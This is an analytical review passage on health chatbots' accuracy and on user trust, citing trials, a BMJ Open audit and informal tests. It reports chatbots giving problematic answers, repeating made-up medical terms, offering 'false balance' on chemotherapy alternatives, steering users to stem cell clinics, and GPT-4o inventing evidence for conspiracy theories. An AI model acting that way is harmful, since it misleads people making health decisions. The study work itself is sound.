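Fewer than half of users would probably check a chatbot's claims at home, where they have no button for doing so. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, while 30 had followed the advice.

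### False claims in a chat and on a page

Both versions of Aida were chats, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have believed a leaflet less. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) came closer to that comparison in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 Polish adults two true and two false health texts, with all four laid out as either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. The false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. People rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

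| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Format had no detectable effect on how credible participants found the true texts. They rated the false texts 0.38 points more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.63), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. If this holds for real conversations, an agency that put its material into a chat would make any errors more credible without making the accurate content more so.

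The forum posts did even better than the chatbot, so the effect is not specific to AI. The posts had a username that suggested medical expertise, while the articles had a photograph and sharing buttons. Any of these details could have affected the results. The researchers also excluded 49 people who misremembered which format they had seen, which may have made the groups less comparable.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments with a similar but less consistent result. The 1,222 participants were given identical passages of general knowledge, some containing errors, as an encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing or a voice assistant. In the second experiment, people were worse at telling accurate passages from faulty ones when the chatbot typed them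 than when they were on the encyclopedia page (p = 0.029). That difference was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.21).

Both studies tested only a conversational format. Participants did not interact with a chatbot, so they could not object or ask for a source. No published experiment appears to have compared a live chatbot that makes false health claims with a static page containing the same claims.

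### How often the trial chatbots were wrong

The chatbots in the health trials made few errors. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, the trial of 7,368 Americans, a separate AI model with web search checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims. The claims averaged 95.4 out of 100 for accuracy, and 0.4% were medically inaccurate.

The chatbot made about 60 wrong claims. If a third of the participants talked with it about HPV, it made about six claims per conversation, and at most one conversation in 40 contained a medical error. An AI also checked the claims, so it may have missed errors that language models tend to share.

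In Sehgal and colleagues' colorectal trial, two clinicians reviewed 50 of the AI-written pamphlets and 50 chatbot replies and found no errors. With samples this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% across both kinds of message, or about 6% for the chatbot replies alone.

The 2024 conspiracy experiments had a similar check. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of 128 claims accurate, according to TechRadar's *Can AI make you less gullible or is it a conspiracy?*

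These error rates depend on the model's goal. In the 2026 experiments, 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued against conspiracy theories, compared with 22.8% when it argued for them, although it was allowed to invent evidence in both cases. A low error rate in a trial where a model promotes vaccination therefore does not guarantee a low rate when the same model has another goal.

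### Why an audit found far more problems

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, found much worse results. In February 2025, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references.

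The choice of questions explains much of the contrast. The audit covered subjects where misinformation is common and used questions designed to stress-test the models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, a wording that presupposes the benefits. Real people ask such questions, so the audit is a fair test of how chatbots handle them, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. The chatbots also did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition, so the overall figure overstates the problem for vaccine questions.

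The wording of a false medical claim can affect whether a model accepts it. In a study described in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, models accepted medical misinformation about a third of the time overall, but only about 9% of the time when it was written in the casual style of a social media post.

The audit also rated whole answers, whereas the HPV trial rated single claims. If an answer makes 15 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. An answer can also be problematic without containing a false statement. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* reports that chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often said these were unproven but then suggested herbal remedies and special diets. The researchers called this "false balance". Checking each claim separately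 could easily miss it.

The age of the audited models is a good reason not to apply the 49.6% figure to today's chatbots. It does not explain why results were so much better in the HPV trial, because that trial used GPT-4 Turbo, which was more than a year old when the audit took place.

AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) argues that the audit's result is not a quirk of its method, because studies using other methods also found serious weaknesses. In one, chatbots repeated and elaborated on medical terms that the researchers had made up. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is real, but it mostly concerns conversations that start from a user's mistaken idea, because that test and many of the audit's questions began by giving the model false information. Hesitant parents may well start with a mistaken idea, but the HPV trial suggests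 that a model with a clear, accurate goal can handle their mistakes, at least on one well-documented vaccine.

### Vaccine questions and today's chatbots

More recent tests are mostly informal. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes how a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT whether the vaccine causes autism, whether its ingredients are toxic and whether healthy food can protect a child instead. The answers were generally in line with the evidence. When asked what to tell a doctor in support of refusing the vaccine, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through each concern. However, it named a pediatric practice that accepts unvaccinated children. When asked for papers on the vaccine's risks, it said it would separate sound papers from retracted ones but listed none.

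This study asked one chatbot a handful of questions and did not score the answers, so it cannot provide an error rate. Its results are consistent with the audit's finding that chatbots do well on questions about vaccines.

Chatbots still handle some health topics poorly. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some private clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers.

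Restricting a chatbot to official sources would keep out the clinics' marketing, but its accuracy would then depend on the agencies. The White House launched such a chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026. The physician Céline Gounder tested it for CBS News with 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Gounder points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. If one of those agencies publishes a false claim about a vaccine, the chatbot can repeat the error, just as the agency's leaflets would, and still pass any check against official sources.
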